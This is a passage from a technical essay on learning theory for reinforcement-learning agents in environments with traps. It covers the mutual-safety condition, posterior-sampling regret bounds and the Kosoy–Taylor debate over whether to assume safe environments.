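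Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, still start from the result that an agent that learns to act optimally in general environments must eventually try every finite sequence of actions. They give up optimality and compare their agent with the best of several mentors. Their performance theorem again compares policies from the agent's current history, so an agent could satisfy it even after ruining its own prospects and its mentors'. They need a separate theorem to limit which things the agent does before a mentor has done them.

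### What the theorem leaves open for narrower classes

The argument relies on the class containing an environment in which trying the dangerous plan once more brings lasting reward. An agent that can't exclude any computable environment always has to allow for one, but an agent with a narrower class may not have to. If we remove $\nu_1$ from the example with the button, the policy that always waits is asymptotically optimal and safe. If we then add ten levers with unknown payouts, an agent can find the best lever without ever pressing the button, as long as the button brings reward 0 forever in every environment of the class and the levers do no lasting harm.

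Destruction is certain only if the agent also has to repeat its experiments forever. In a finite class, one attempt may be enough to identify the true environment. Suppose any attempt reveals the true environment but destroys the agent with probability 1%. An agent that makes only one attempt survives with probability 99%. Its regret is still linear if the attempt brings no lasting benefit, because the attempt is a trap that loses about 1% of the long-run value.

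Whether an agent enters a trap also depends on how it explores. Leike and colleagues contrast posterior sampling with agents that explore to gain information. Suppose the button leads to reward 0 forever in every environment in the class, but what the agent would observe there differs between environments. An agent that seeks information has a reason to press the button, while one that uses posterior sampling does not. The posterior sampling agent enters a trap only if doing so is part of an optimal policy for some environment it still considers possible.

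## Classes in which each hypothesis's best policy is safe under the others, 2017

Suppose no action that is optimal in one environment of a class is a trap in another. Then a posterior-sampling agent never enters a trap, whichever environment it is in. It can recover from any mistake it makes, and a finite class of this kind is learnable.

The argument below derives this condition and its theorem from two lemmas in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. The paper states neither the condition nor the theorem. It relies on a mentor to keep the agent out of traps, whereas the argument here relies on a property of the class.

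### The condition

Let $M_1, \dots, M_N$ be finite MDPs with the same states, actions, rewards and starting state, but different transition probabilities. For each $M_k$, choose a policy $\pi_k$ that is optimal in $M_k$ from every state, for all discount factors close enough to 1. Let $\mathcal{H}_j$ be the set of histories that can occur in $M_j$ if the agent always follows one of these $N$ policies but may switch between them at any step. The class is *mutually safe* if, for some choice of the policies,

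$$\pi_i(h) \text{ is a safe action in } M_j \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and every } h \in \mathcal{H}_j.$$

The Heaven-or-Hell problem fails this test because the best policy for each environment presses the button that is a trap in the other. A class of communicating MDPs passes because such MDPs have no traps. Any class with a single environment also passes, however dangerous that environment is, because an optimal policy takes only safe actions there.

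The condition covers histories in which the agent switches policies because a policy that is safe when followed from the start can be unsafe after a switch. In a constructed example, an agent in a hall can enter room 1, 2 or 3. In $M_k$, room $k$ gives a reward of 1 per step and the other two rooms give 0. Each room also has two inner doors, labelled with the numbers of the other rooms. In $M_k$, an inner door labelled $k$ leads to room $k$, and every other inner door leads to a pit where the reward is 0 forever. The best policy for $M_k$ enters room $k$ and stays there, or takes door $k$ if the agent is in another room.

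Each of these policies is safe in all three environments if the agent follows it from the hall. An agent in $M_2$ that enters room 1 and stays there earns nothing, but it can still leave by door 2. However, once the agent has found that room 1 earns it nothing, it cannot tell $M_2$ from $M_3$, and the door that is right in one leads to the pit in the other. Whichever room the agent tries first, its long-run average regrets in the three environments add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is $1/3$ or more and the class is not learnable.

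The restriction to histories in $\mathcal{H}_j$ also makes the condition easier to meet, because the hypotheses can differ on what is safe in situations that none of these policies leads to.

### Why regret can be measured one episode at a time

The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all $N$ hypotheses. It then uses posterior sampling, drawing one policy $\pi_k$ for each episode of $L$ steps and following it throughout. After each episode, it discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta < 1/N$ and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

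Nothing resets the agent between episodes, so a mistake in one can reduce its reward in all later ones. Proposition A.5 of the post limits this effect for an agent that takes only safe actions. Let $g_n$ be the average reward per step that the agent loses within episode $n$ because it doesn't switch to the true environment's optimal policy when the episode begins. (Averages within an episode are discounted, and the first episode is number 0.) Then

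$$\text{discounted regret} \;\le\; (1-\gamma^L)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{nL} g_n \;+\; \frac{2\tau}{L}.$$

The number $\tau$ measures how much reward an agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. It is the largest absolute slope of the optimal value $V(s,\cdot)$ between $\gamma$ and 1, over all states $s$.

To prove the bound, let $\pi^{(n)}$ be the policy that behaves like the agent for $n$ episodes and optimally from then on. The policy $\pi^{(0)}$ is optimal, and the value of $\pi^{(n)}$ approaches the agent's value as $n$ grows. The regret is therefore the sum over $n$ of the differences in value between $\pi^{(n)}$ and $\pi^{(n+1)}$.

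These two policies act identically before episode $n$, and both act optimally after it. They differ in the reward they collect during the episode, which gives the term with $g_n$, and in the state they reach by its end. For a safe action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^0(s')\big] = Q^0(s,a) = V^0(s),$$

where $V^0(s)$ is the best long-run average reward from $s$. Safe actions therefore leave the expected value of $V^0$ unchanged, and both policies end the episode with the same expected $V^0$. Since $V(s,\gamma)$ differs from $V^0(s)$ by at most $\tau(1-\gamma)$, the difference between the states they reach is worth at most $2\tau(1-\gamma)$. Adding this up over all episodes, with discounting, gives at most $2\tau/L$.

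The machine that jams for ten steps when forced has $\tau = 10$, so the last term is at most 0.02 with episodes of 1,000 steps. A trap would invalidate the proof because it lowers the expected $V^0$ by a fixed amount, no matter how patient the agent is.

The 2017 post gives the last term only up to a constant. *More precise regret bound for DRL* gives the factor $2\tau$ and a way to estimate $\tau$. If, under an optimal policy, the distribution of the agent's state approaches its long-run pattern at least as fast as $F\lambda^n$, and this pattern repeats with period at most $P$, then $\tau$ is at most $F\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda} + P$. With $F = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $P = 1$, the bound is 20.

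An agent can also start a new episode each time it returns to a fixed reference state. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the agent draws a new hypothesis at each return. An agent that might never return to such a state can use episodes of fixed length instead.

### Why an episode with regret yields information

Proposition A.1 connects the loss within an episode to what the agent learns from it. Let $K$ be the true hypothesis and $J$ the one the agent draws. Given the history so far, they are independent and have the same distribution $\zeta$, namely the agent's beliefs. Let $U$ be the average reward in the episode, and let $u_{kj}$ be its expected value when $k$ is true and the agent follows $\pi_j$. The expected loss is

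$$G = \sum_k \zeta(k)\,u_{kk} - \sum_{k,j}\zeta(k)\zeta(j)\,u_{kj}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward of an agent that knows the truth. Because $J$ and $K$ have the same distribution, it is also the average reward that the drawn hypothesis predicts for its own policy. So if the agent expects to earn less than it would if it knew the truth, it also expects to earn less than the drawn hypothesis predicts, and this shortfall is evidence about which hypothesis is true.

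To make this exact, measure the agent's uncertainty by the entropy $-\sum_k \zeta(k)\ln\zeta(k)$, which is at most $\ln N$. The information $I$ from an episode is the expected fall in entropy when the agent observes $J$ and $U$. The proposition says that

$$I \;\ge\; 2\,\zeta_{\min}\,G^2,$$

where $\zeta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability among the hypotheses the agent still considers.

The draw $J$ alone says nothing about $K$, so all the information comes from the reward. It equals the average, over $k$ and $j$, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of $U$ when $k$ is true and its distribution when the truth is unknown, with the agent following $\pi_j$ in both cases. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two expected rewards. Writing $\bar u_j = \sum_k \zeta(k)u_{kj}$ and keeping only the terms with $k=j$,

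$$I \;\ge\; 2\sum_j \zeta(j)^2\,(u_{jj}-\bar u_j)^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\zeta_{\min}\sum_j\zeta(j)\,(u_{jj}-\bar u_j)^2 \;\ge\; 2\,\zeta_{\min}\,G^2.$$

The last step holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

With two equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ units of uncertainty. An expected loss of 0.1 per step implies that it gains at least 0.01 units of information, so it can't keep losing reward at that rate for many episodes without identifying the true hypothesis.

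*Entropic regret I deterministic MDPs* credits the idea of bounding regret by information to Russo and Van Roy, who had used it earlier for bandits.

### Adding up the losses

In a mutually safe class, the agent takes only safe actions, so Proposition A.5 applies. The weights $(1-\gamma^L)\gamma^{nL}$ add up to 1 and none exceeds $(1-\gamma)L$. Write $G_n$ and $I_n$ for the expected loss and the information in episode $n$. As long as every remaining hypothesis has probability at least $\eta$, Proposition A.1 gives $G_n^2 \le I_n/(2\eta)$, so

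$$\sum_n (1-\gamma^L)\gamma^{nL}\,\mathbb{E}[G_n] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L}{2\eta}\sum_n \mathbb{E}[I_n]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{2\eta}}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the agent can't gain more information in total than its initial uncertainty, $\ln N$.

The agent may also discard the true hypothesis. It discards at most $N-1$ hypotheses, each when its probability is below $\eta$, so the probability of this error is at most $(N-1)\eta$. The proof uses an imagined agent whose beliefs stay exact because a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to discard it. The two agents behave identically unless the error occurs, so their expected rewards differ by at most $(N-1)\eta$.

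Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, discounted regret is therefore at most

$$(N-1)\,\eta \;+\; \frac{2\bar\tau}{L} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L\ln N}{2\eta}},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average of $\tau$ over the hypotheses. Regret is never negative, so in any single environment it is at most $N$ times this amount.

The choice of episode length trades off the second term against the third. If episodes are short, the agent often changes its policy and may have to recover from the state the last one left it in. If they are long, it follows a bad draw for many steps before drawing again. Following Kosoy, we can take $\eta = (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $L$ close to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. All three terms are then of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, which goes to zero as $\gamma \to 1$, so the class is learnable, with total regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

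The agent discards improbable hypotheses because the information guaranteed by Proposition A.1 shrinks with the factor $\zeta_{\min}$, the smallest probability of any hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses each have probability close to 1/2 and a third has probability one in a million. The agent may still be losing a lot of reward by confusing the first two, but the proposition guarantees almost no information. Discarding the third hypothesis restores a useful bound. The threshold for discarding hypotheses has to fall as the agent becomes more patient, or the risk of discarding the true hypothesis would remain.

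In a mutually safe class, a sharper inequality makes discarding unnecessary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $G^2 \le N\sum_j\zeta(j)^2(u_{jj}-\bar u_j)^2$, so $I \ge 2G^2/N$ whatever the smallest probability is. The agent can then keep all its hypotheses, and the bound on average regret becomes

$$\frac{2\bar\tau}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)L\,N\ln N}{2}}.$$

With $L$ close to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/3}$, this is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/3}$, and total regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. In Kosoy's 2019 version of the algorithm, discarding also lets the agent take an action despite a small probability that the action is unsafe.

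If the prior is unequal, its entropy replaces $\ln N$. With two hypotheses at 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.056 instead of 0.69. The bound then applies to regret averaged with the same weights, so it constrains regret less tightly in the improbable environment.

The theorem extends to countable mutually safe classes. Every finite subset of such a class is also mutually safe and therefore learnable, so the whole class is learnable by the diagonal argument, though without a common rate.

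### Nearby theorems that exclude traps

*Entropic regret I deterministic MDPs* contains a similar theorem for deterministic environments. The theorem assumes that every action is safe in every state under every hypothesis. But the paper's version of Proposition A.5 requires only that the actions the agent takes are safe, so this part of the proof would still work if there were traps that the agent never enters.

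*Dimensional regret without resets* obtains a better rate, of order $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$, under a stronger assumption. The best long-run average must be the same from every state, so the agent can't lose long-run value even by bad luck. Suppose an unavoidable coin toss sends the agent permanently to a good or a bad room. This environment satisfies the earlier assumption, since no action is worse than another, but violates the stronger one.

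Unlike the recoverability condition of Leike and colleagues, mutual safety allows unrecoverable states and restricts only what the optimal policies do.

### A machine with a ruinous setting

In a constructed example, a machine has three settings. Settings 1 and 2 each make one part per step, and a good part brings reward 1. Under $M_1$, setting 1 makes good parts 80% of the time and setting 2 makes them 60% of the time. Under $M_2$, these figures are swapped. Changing between settings 1 and 2 takes ten steps without reward. Under both hypotheses, setting 3 overloads the machine and destroys it.

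Overloading is a trap with $\Delta = 0.8$. Both MDPs have infinite diameter, so the standard regret bounds guarantee nothing, and an agent that explored at random would avoid the trap for ten choices less than 2% of the time. But the best policy uses only setting 1 in $M_1$ and only setting 2 in $M_2$. Using the wrong one of these two settings reduces reward only temporarily, so the class is mutually safe, and a posterior-sampling agent never tries setting 3.

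Here $\tau$ is about 16, since the agent may have to complete one change of setting and then reverse it. For an effective horizon of a hundred million steps and episodes of 8,000 steps, the sharper bound on average regret is about 0.012, or more than a million parts in total. The agent does far better than this. If it starts in setting 1 and uses episodes of a hundred steps, it loses at most about twenty parts in expectation, because a hundred parts are usually enough to tell the hypotheses apart. The bound is loose because Proposition A.1 treats the average reward of an episode as a single noisy observation, however many steps the episode contains.

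The class can be mutually safe even if the hypotheses differ on whether setting 3 is dangerous. Suppose that under $M_2$ overloading is harmless and makes good parts half the time. Setting 2 is still better under $M_2$, so neither hypothesis's best policy uses setting 3. If overloading made good parts 80% of the time under $M_2$, it would tie with setting 2, and $M_2$ would have one optimal policy that is safe under $M_1$ and another that is ruinous there. The condition would still hold, but the agent would have to break the tie in favour of setting 2.

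Adding one hypothesis under which overloading is the best policy can make the class unlearnable. Let $M_3$ be identical to $M_1$ except that overloading makes a good part on every step forever. The agent can't distinguish $M_3$ from $M_1$ without overloading the machine. Suppose that in $M_1$ it spends an expected share $p$ of its time after an overload. Its average regret is then $0.8p$ in $M_1$ and at least $0.2(1-p)$ in $M_3$, so the larger of the two is at least 0.16 for every $p$.

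### A learnable class that is not mutually safe

Mutual safety is sufficient for learning but not necessary. In a constructed variant of the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the agent has a third action, "look", which gives reward 0 for one step and reveals which button is good. An agent that looks first and then presses the good button earns $T-1$ over $T$ steps in either environment. Its total regret is 1, so its average regret is $1/T$ and the class is learnable.

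But the class is not mutually safe, because each environment's optimal policy presses a button that is a trap in the other environment. It presses that button at once, since an agent that knows the environment has no reason to look. A posterior-sampling agent follows these policies, so it never looks and does no better than it would without the third action.

The Bayes-optimal policy accounts for the agent's uncertainty. The expected reward is $T/2$ from pressing at once and $T-1$ from looking first, so under this policy the agent looks first whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

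## Classes whose hypotheses share a safe policy, and the dispute over assuming one, from 2018

In the example with the "look" action, each environment's optimal policy is unsafe in the other environment, but looking first and then pressing the good button is safe in both. This suggests a weaker requirement than mutual safety, that the hypotheses share at least one safe policy, which need not be optimal in any of them. Every learnable class of finite MDPs meets this requirement, at least approximately, but so do some classes that no agent can learn.

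### Every learnable class has a common, nearly safe policy

Let $M$ be a finite MDP in the class, and let $\Delta_M$ be the size of its smallest trap. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, an agent that takes a trap in $M$ loses at least $\Delta_M/2$ in value at that step. Discounted regret is the discounted sum of the value lost at each step, and the loss at a step is never negative, so

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n \Pr(a_n \text{ is a trap in } M) \;\le\; \frac{2}{\Delta_M}\times \text{discounted regret in } M.$$

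The left side is the expected number of traps the agent takes, with later ones counting less. The policies $\pi_\gamma$ are *nearly safe* in $M$ if this number goes to zero as $\gamma \to 1$. Policies that learn the class have vanishing regret in every member, so they are nearly safe in every member. For example, if the smallest trap has size 0.1 and discounted regret is 0.001, the expected number is at most 0.02, and the agent takes a trap within the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps with probability at most about 5%.

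In 2018, Kosoy pointed out that assuming a safe policy is a weak restriction. Suppose we fix a base policy and admit only the environments in which it stays out of traps. For any learnable class, we can choose the learning algorithm itself as the base policy, which admits the whole class. The assumption that some common policy is safe excludes the Heaven-or-Hell problem, but it can't exclude any class that an agent could have learned. To make the assumption stronger, we have to restrict the base policy in advance, and Kosoy suggested limiting its computational complexity.

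Requiring a safe policy with a short program can rule out nearly all of a set of environments, even when each is learnable on its own. In a constructed example, a lock has a thousand stages. At each stage, one of two identical levers opens the next stage and the other kills the agent. After the last stage, the reward is 1 forever. There are $2^{1000}$ possible locks, and each deterministic policy survives only one of them. Fewer than $2^{980}$ programs are shorter than 980 bits, so together they open fewer than one lock in a million.

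### A safe policy may teach the agent nothing

Adding a "wait" button to the Heaven-or-Hell problem gives the agent an action that is safe in both environments. Pressing it brings reward 1/2 for one step and changes nothing else, so the agent can still press $\alpha$ or $\beta$ later. A long-run average reward of 1 therefore remains achievable after waiting, and an agent that always waits never falls into a trap.

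Suppose the agent waits for $w$ steps and then presses $\alpha$ or $\beta$. In each environment it earns $w/2$ while waiting. After that it earns $T-w$ in one environment and nothing in the other. Its rewards in the two environments add up to $w + (T-w) = T$, while the informed policies earn $2T$ between them, so

$$R_T(\pi,\mu_1) + R_T(\pi,\mu_2) = T.$$

This is true for every $w$ from 0 to $T$, so it also holds for an agent that chooses $w$ at random. The larger of the two average regrets is at least 1/2, as it was without the extra button. Waiting forever gives an average regret of 1/2 in both environments.

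With a higher reward for waiting, the agent loses less but still can't learn. If waiting gives a reward of $c > 1/2$ per step, the agent's total rewards in the two environments add up to at most $2cT$. Its worst-case average regret is then at least $1-c$, and it can do no better than wait forever.

The agent also needs its safe behaviour to reveal enough for it to act well. Suppose that a policy $b$ takes only safe actions in every environment of a finite class of MDPs. Suppose also that after following $b$ for $L$ steps, the agent can choose an optimal policy for the true environment with a probability of error of at most $\delta$. If it follows $b$ for $L$ steps and then switches to the policy it has chosen,

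$$\text{discounted regret} \;\le\; (L + 2\tau)(1-\gamma) + \delta,$$

where $\tau$ again measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. The agent gives up at most $L(1-\gamma)$ in reward while it gathers evidence. Safe actions don't change the expected best long-run average, so ending up in an inconvenient state costs at most another $2\tau(1-\gamma)$. A wrong choice of policy costs at most 1. If the agent can make $\delta$ as small as it likes by increasing $L$, the class is learnable.

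For instance, suppose that each look gives no reward and points to the good button only 60% of the time, independently of the other looks. After 700 looks, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a million. Over a million steps, the agent then loses 700 units of reward by looking and, in expectation, less than one unit by pressing the wrong button.

In this example we can name the safe policy and say why its observations are informative. Known safe actions can serve the same purpose, as in Kosoy's later "expanding safety envelope", and so can a mentor's behaviour.

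### Three buttons, one of them fatal

Comparing hypotheses two at a time doesn't show whether they all share a safe policy. In a constructed example with three buttons and three environments, the agent must press one button on the first step, and its choice is permanent. In environment $\mu_i$, button $i$ gives reward 0 forever, and either of the others gives reward 1 forever.

Any two of these environments form a learnable class. If the agent knows that it is in $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$, it presses button 3 and has no regret. Button 2 is safe for the pair $\mu_1$ and $\mu_3$, and button 1 for the pair $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$. But no button is safe in all three environments. If the agent presses button $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

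$$R_T(\pi,\mu_i) = p_i T, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1.$$

The three regrets add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/3$ or more. Choosing a button uniformly at random gives a regret of exactly $T/3$ in each environment. The class is not learnable, and its lowest worst-case average regret is 1/3.

With $n$ buttons and $n$ environments, any $n-1$ of the environments share one safe button, but the full class has a worst-case average regret of $1/n$. A countable class is learnable if every finite subset is, but this example shows that checking only subsets up to some fixed size is never enough.

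The same calculation works for any $N$ environments that look alike until the agent's first action. Suppose every possible first action is a trap of size at least $\Delta$ in at least one of these environments. Then, whatever the agent does, its average regrets in the $N$ environments add up to at least $\Delta$ in the limit, so its average regret is at least $\Delta/N$ in at least one environment. The Heaven-or-Hell problem is the case with $N = 2$ and $\Delta = 1$.

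With a hundred buttons, an agent that presses at random keeps 99% of the reward in every environment. The class is still unlearnable, because the 1% loss does not shrink as the horizon grows.

The class becomes learnable again if there are infinitely many choices. Suppose the agent types a whole number in binary and confirms it, and the number $i$ is fatal only in $\mu_i$. Over a million steps, the agent can pick a number between one and a million at random. Typing it takes about twenty steps, and the risk of picking the fatal number adds at most another unit to the expected loss. Over a longer horizon, the agent picks from a larger range. Any finite set of these environments has a number that is safe in all of them, whereas with finitely many buttons, no button is safe in the whole class.

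### A sequence of ever stronger learners

In the comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda for AI alignment, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued about whether to assume that the environment is safe in some such way. Kosoy wanted to define intelligence by a guarantee of good performance, and no agent can have such a guarantee for all computable environments. A mentor who knows the dangers helps a single agent, as parents help children. But humanity as a whole had no mentor. Some of its knowledge may have come from evolution, through genes, but the chain of teachers cannot go back forever.

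Kosoy's first suggestion was that humanity happens to live in a favourable environment. It is hard for one person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then roughly resemble learning with resets, with each life as one episode.

Taylor answered that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. Taylor's examples were mutually assured destruction and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Taylor thought the principles behind such thinking generalize better than learning theory can prove.

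Part of this was a misunderstanding. By "learning", Kosoy only meant that the agent doesn't know the true environment at first, and it can think in any way it likes. Each generation also inherits the knowledge of earlier ones, as a learner carries knowledge from one episode to the next. Kosoy added that CFCs were weak evidence against a favourable environment, because they don't let a small group destroy humanity and, as far as Kosoy knew, governments acted only after some of the damage was visible. CFCs therefore differ from a danger that people have to handle correctly the first time.

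Kosoy supported the assumption by noting that billions of years of blind variation have produced no gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth, which is hard to explain unless great destruction is difficult to cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss the question if one had. Taylor objected that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of humans die would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild.

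Kosoy then proposed a more careful version. It assumes a sequence of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$, each more powerful than the one before, such that:

1. $A_0$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$.
2. After $A_0$ has run for a time $T_0$, with $\varepsilon_0T_0$ much smaller than 1, $A_1$ can take over with the knowledge gained so far and fall into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$.
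3. The same holds for $A_2$ and every later learner.

The learners could be evolution, humanity and then individuals or small groups, or stages in a single agent's exploration. Either way, the agent can safely explore each new layer of reality because it has already studied the previous ones.

The probability of ever falling into a trap is at most $\varepsilon_0T_0 + \varepsilon_1T_1 + \dots$, so later learners have to be safer if they run for longer. Suppose $A_0$ runs for 1,000 steps at a risk of one in a million per step, and each successor runs ten times as long at a hundredth of the risk per step. The total risk is then about 0.11%. If the risk stayed at one in a million per step, the agent would probably have fallen into a trap after 700,000 steps. Even a total risk of 0.11% leaves some permanent regret, so for the class to be learnable, a more patient agent must also be able to start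 with safer learners.

Kosoy's three conditions are also not enough. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem with a "wait" button, a sequence of learners that all wait satisfies all three conditions with zero risk, but average regret stays at 1/2. Each learner must also find out what its successors need to do well.

### Nuclear war as a test case

Taylor's strongest objection was that people can't fully explore the layer they are in now, because full exploration would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Avoiding such a war takes constant thought, and trial and error would not be enough.

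Kosoy replied that this was the opposite of the proposal. People already know from earlier layers that nuclear war is a bad idea, so they don't have to try it. The aim was to describe the environments in which an agent can always learn enough about a trap before reaching it. Even an agent that uses posterior sampling doesn't have to try an action that its beliefs already rule out.

But beliefs rarely rule anything out completely. Taylor supposed that there is a 5% chance that nuclear war would be good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. A posterior-sampling agent would then have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it draws a hypothesis. Taylor objected to the idea that an algorithm that can handle only Kosoy's class of environments would be safe to run in the real world, but not to studying that class.

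Kosoy expected that the agent would discard the pro-war hypothesis first. The agent starts with a policy suited to the more likely hypothesis, so it loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true. This is a reason to give up on doing well under that hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false. Kosoy had already sketched a formula that makes the same kind of choice. It starts from an unbiased prior $w$ and replaces it with an "optimistic" prior $\xi$ that satisfies

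$$\xi(\mu) = \frac{1}{Z}\,w(\mu)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta \cdot \text{regret of } \pi^\xi \text{ in } \mu\big).$$

Here $\pi^\xi$ is the Bayes-optimal policy for $\xi$ (Kosoy also lets it make some random errors, which the examples below leave out), $\beta$ sets the strength of the optimism, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equation lowers the probability of environments in which the agent would do badly. Because $\xi$ and the policy depend on each other, the equation can have several solutions.

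The Heaven-or-Hell problem with equal priors and $\beta = 5$ has a solution in which the agent, without any evidence, gives $\mu_1$ a probability of 99.3% and presses $\beta$. In the mirror-image solution, the agent gives $\mu_2$ the same probability and presses $\alpha$, again without evidence.

We can also put made-up numbers on Taylor's example. Suppose there is a 95% probability that peace has value 1 and war has value 0, and a 5% probability that war has value 1 and peace has value 1/2. With $\beta = 5$, the equation has one solution in which the agent keeps the peace and lowers the probability of the pro-war hypothesis from 5% to 0.4%, and another in which it raises that probability to 89% and starts the war. Kosoy mentioned the option of keeping only Pareto-efficient solutions, which would remove the second one here because its expected regret is about fifty times as high. We still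 can't use that rule to choose between the two solutions of the Heaven-or-Hell problem.

### Physical reasons for expecting safety

Taylor called the formula a hack because it makes the agent assume that the world is good to it in some general, magical way. Taylor compared this to assuming that things end up lower than expected rather than using a theory of gravity. A real theory would specify which features of the world make so many traps avoidable, and Taylor listed several candidates.

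Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally. Most effects of a local action eventually fade, for example into heat. The butterfly effect is consistent with this, because unpredictable effects can be treated statistically. Years after an earthquake, what still matters is roughly how much production and health the region lost. When a small change has large, predictable effects, as in a computer, someone has usually built and maintained the system that allows this, so at least some agents can understand it.

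Other features on the list concern learning from others or on a smaller scale. A city behaves in some ways like a nation, so people can learn about large things by studying small ones. If there are many copies of an agent, they can try different strategies, and the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail. Parents make their children's surroundings safer, and an agent's designer can build in useful beliefs.

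Kosoy found these principles reasonable and restated several of them as one assumption, that humanity can in effect reverse whatever happens as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". Applying too much probably means departing too far from some baseline policy. Large-scale physical processes are strictly irreversible, but a lasting source of usable energy such as the sun can make up for that. The assumption could also allow irreversible damage that stays local, provided there is enough space elsewhere.

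This version restricts the base policy, so it assumes more than the trivial claim that some safe policy exists. Kosoy adopted it for evolution and human civilization in a later breakdown of the problem of traps, arguing that locality and thermodynamics make random behaviour unlikely to do irreversible damage on a global scale. Acting at random is about as simple as a policy can be, and whether it is safe depends on physics. The assumption gives little reassurance about nuclear weapons, because people built them by applying a great deal of optimization power.

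Kosoy also suggested that distant dangers would be predictable under a mathematical assumption, analyticity. A function is analytic, roughly, if a power series describes it around every point, and its values in a small region then determine it everywhere. By contrast, a program with an "if" clause can behave one way throughout the region an agent has studied and differently outside it. The environments $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ differ only in such a clause, which takes effect when the agent presses a button. Kosoy thought that one could study the analyticity assumption in MDPs with continuous states, but noted that finding the optimal policy there is infeasible in general.

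### Whether to give up the guarantee

Kosoy challenged Taylor with the two-button example, asking which assumption should exclude one or both of its environments, since a learnable class can't contain both. Taylor answered that neither should be excluded, and that we should give up asymptotic optimality and build something more like AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent with no guarantee that holds for every environment in a broad class. Taylor thought asymptotic guarantees suit limited optimization problems but not decisions that steer a civilization, and that no agent with such a guarantee would both be useful and have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes.

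A Bayes-optimal agent handles Taylor's example sensibly. With the numbers above, it expects 0.05 from war and 0.975 from peace, so it keeps the peace.

Kosoy's first worry about this alternative was computation. If the prior is an explicit list of MDPs without traps, posterior sampling gives a patient agent close to Bayes-optimal performance in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but this no longer holds when there are traps. Kosoy had no proof that every other fast algorithm must fail, and posed the question in a follow-up, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*. A later addition to the post reports that the problem is NP-hard even in deterministic environments, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. With $N$ hypotheses, even getting within some constant times $1/N$ of the best expected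 reward is NP-hard.

A constructed example shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent sets a row of switches, one after another. Each of $N$ environments has a short list of settings that save the agent, such as "switch 1 on, switch 3 off, switch 5 on". Once the agent makes any setting on the list, it receives reward 1 forever. If it reaches the end of the row without making one, it receives 0 forever. Until it is saved, the agent sees only that no setting has saved it yet, so a deterministic policy amounts to a single sequence of settings.

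A sequence is safe in all $N$ environments if it contains at least one setting from every list. Finding such a sequence is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. If one exists, a patient Bayes-optimal agent with equal priors earns an average of about 1. Otherwise at least one environment ruins the agent, so its average is at most about $1 - 1/N$. An algorithm that always came closer to the optimum than this gap could therefore solve satisfiability. The example also shows that it can be hard to determine whether a class has a common safe policy, even when every environment in it is tiny.

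Kosoy also worried about how to explain the success of intelligence. Intelligent creatures outcompete creatures that rely on instinct, and humans evolved in a narrow range of surroundings but have succeeded in very different ones. This is easier to understand if intelligence works in most environments than if it only works on average over some broad collection of them. A Bayesian agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world through what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". For example, it might never raise its left arm because it suspects that doing so leads to hell. People have been more optimistic. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. As far as Kosoy knew, nobody seriously worried about a physics experiment in this way until the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider,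 except perhaps Edward Teller, who suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. By then, physicists knew enough to point to specific dangers.

Taylor replied that evolution tries many simple priors and keeps those that work, so it is no coincidence that the remaining priors suit the world. That explains how an agent gets a good prior without any guarantee across environments. But Taylor granted that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that does well in our universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain this. Learning theory might help people choose a prior, but Taylor did not expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with big decisions.

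The two positions are closer than they sound. Kosoy agreed that intelligence could be defined without regret bounds, but thought this was the wrong approach. Kosoy also admitted a problem with the layered proposal. The claim that agents always know enough about a danger by the time they face it is a claim about the prior as a whole, and it may only amount to assuming that the prior is learnable.

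### The same prior, split into other hypotheses

This problem is connected to the hidden coin that removes the traps from the Heaven-or-Hell problem. What counts as a trap depends on how we split the agent's uncertainty into hypotheses.

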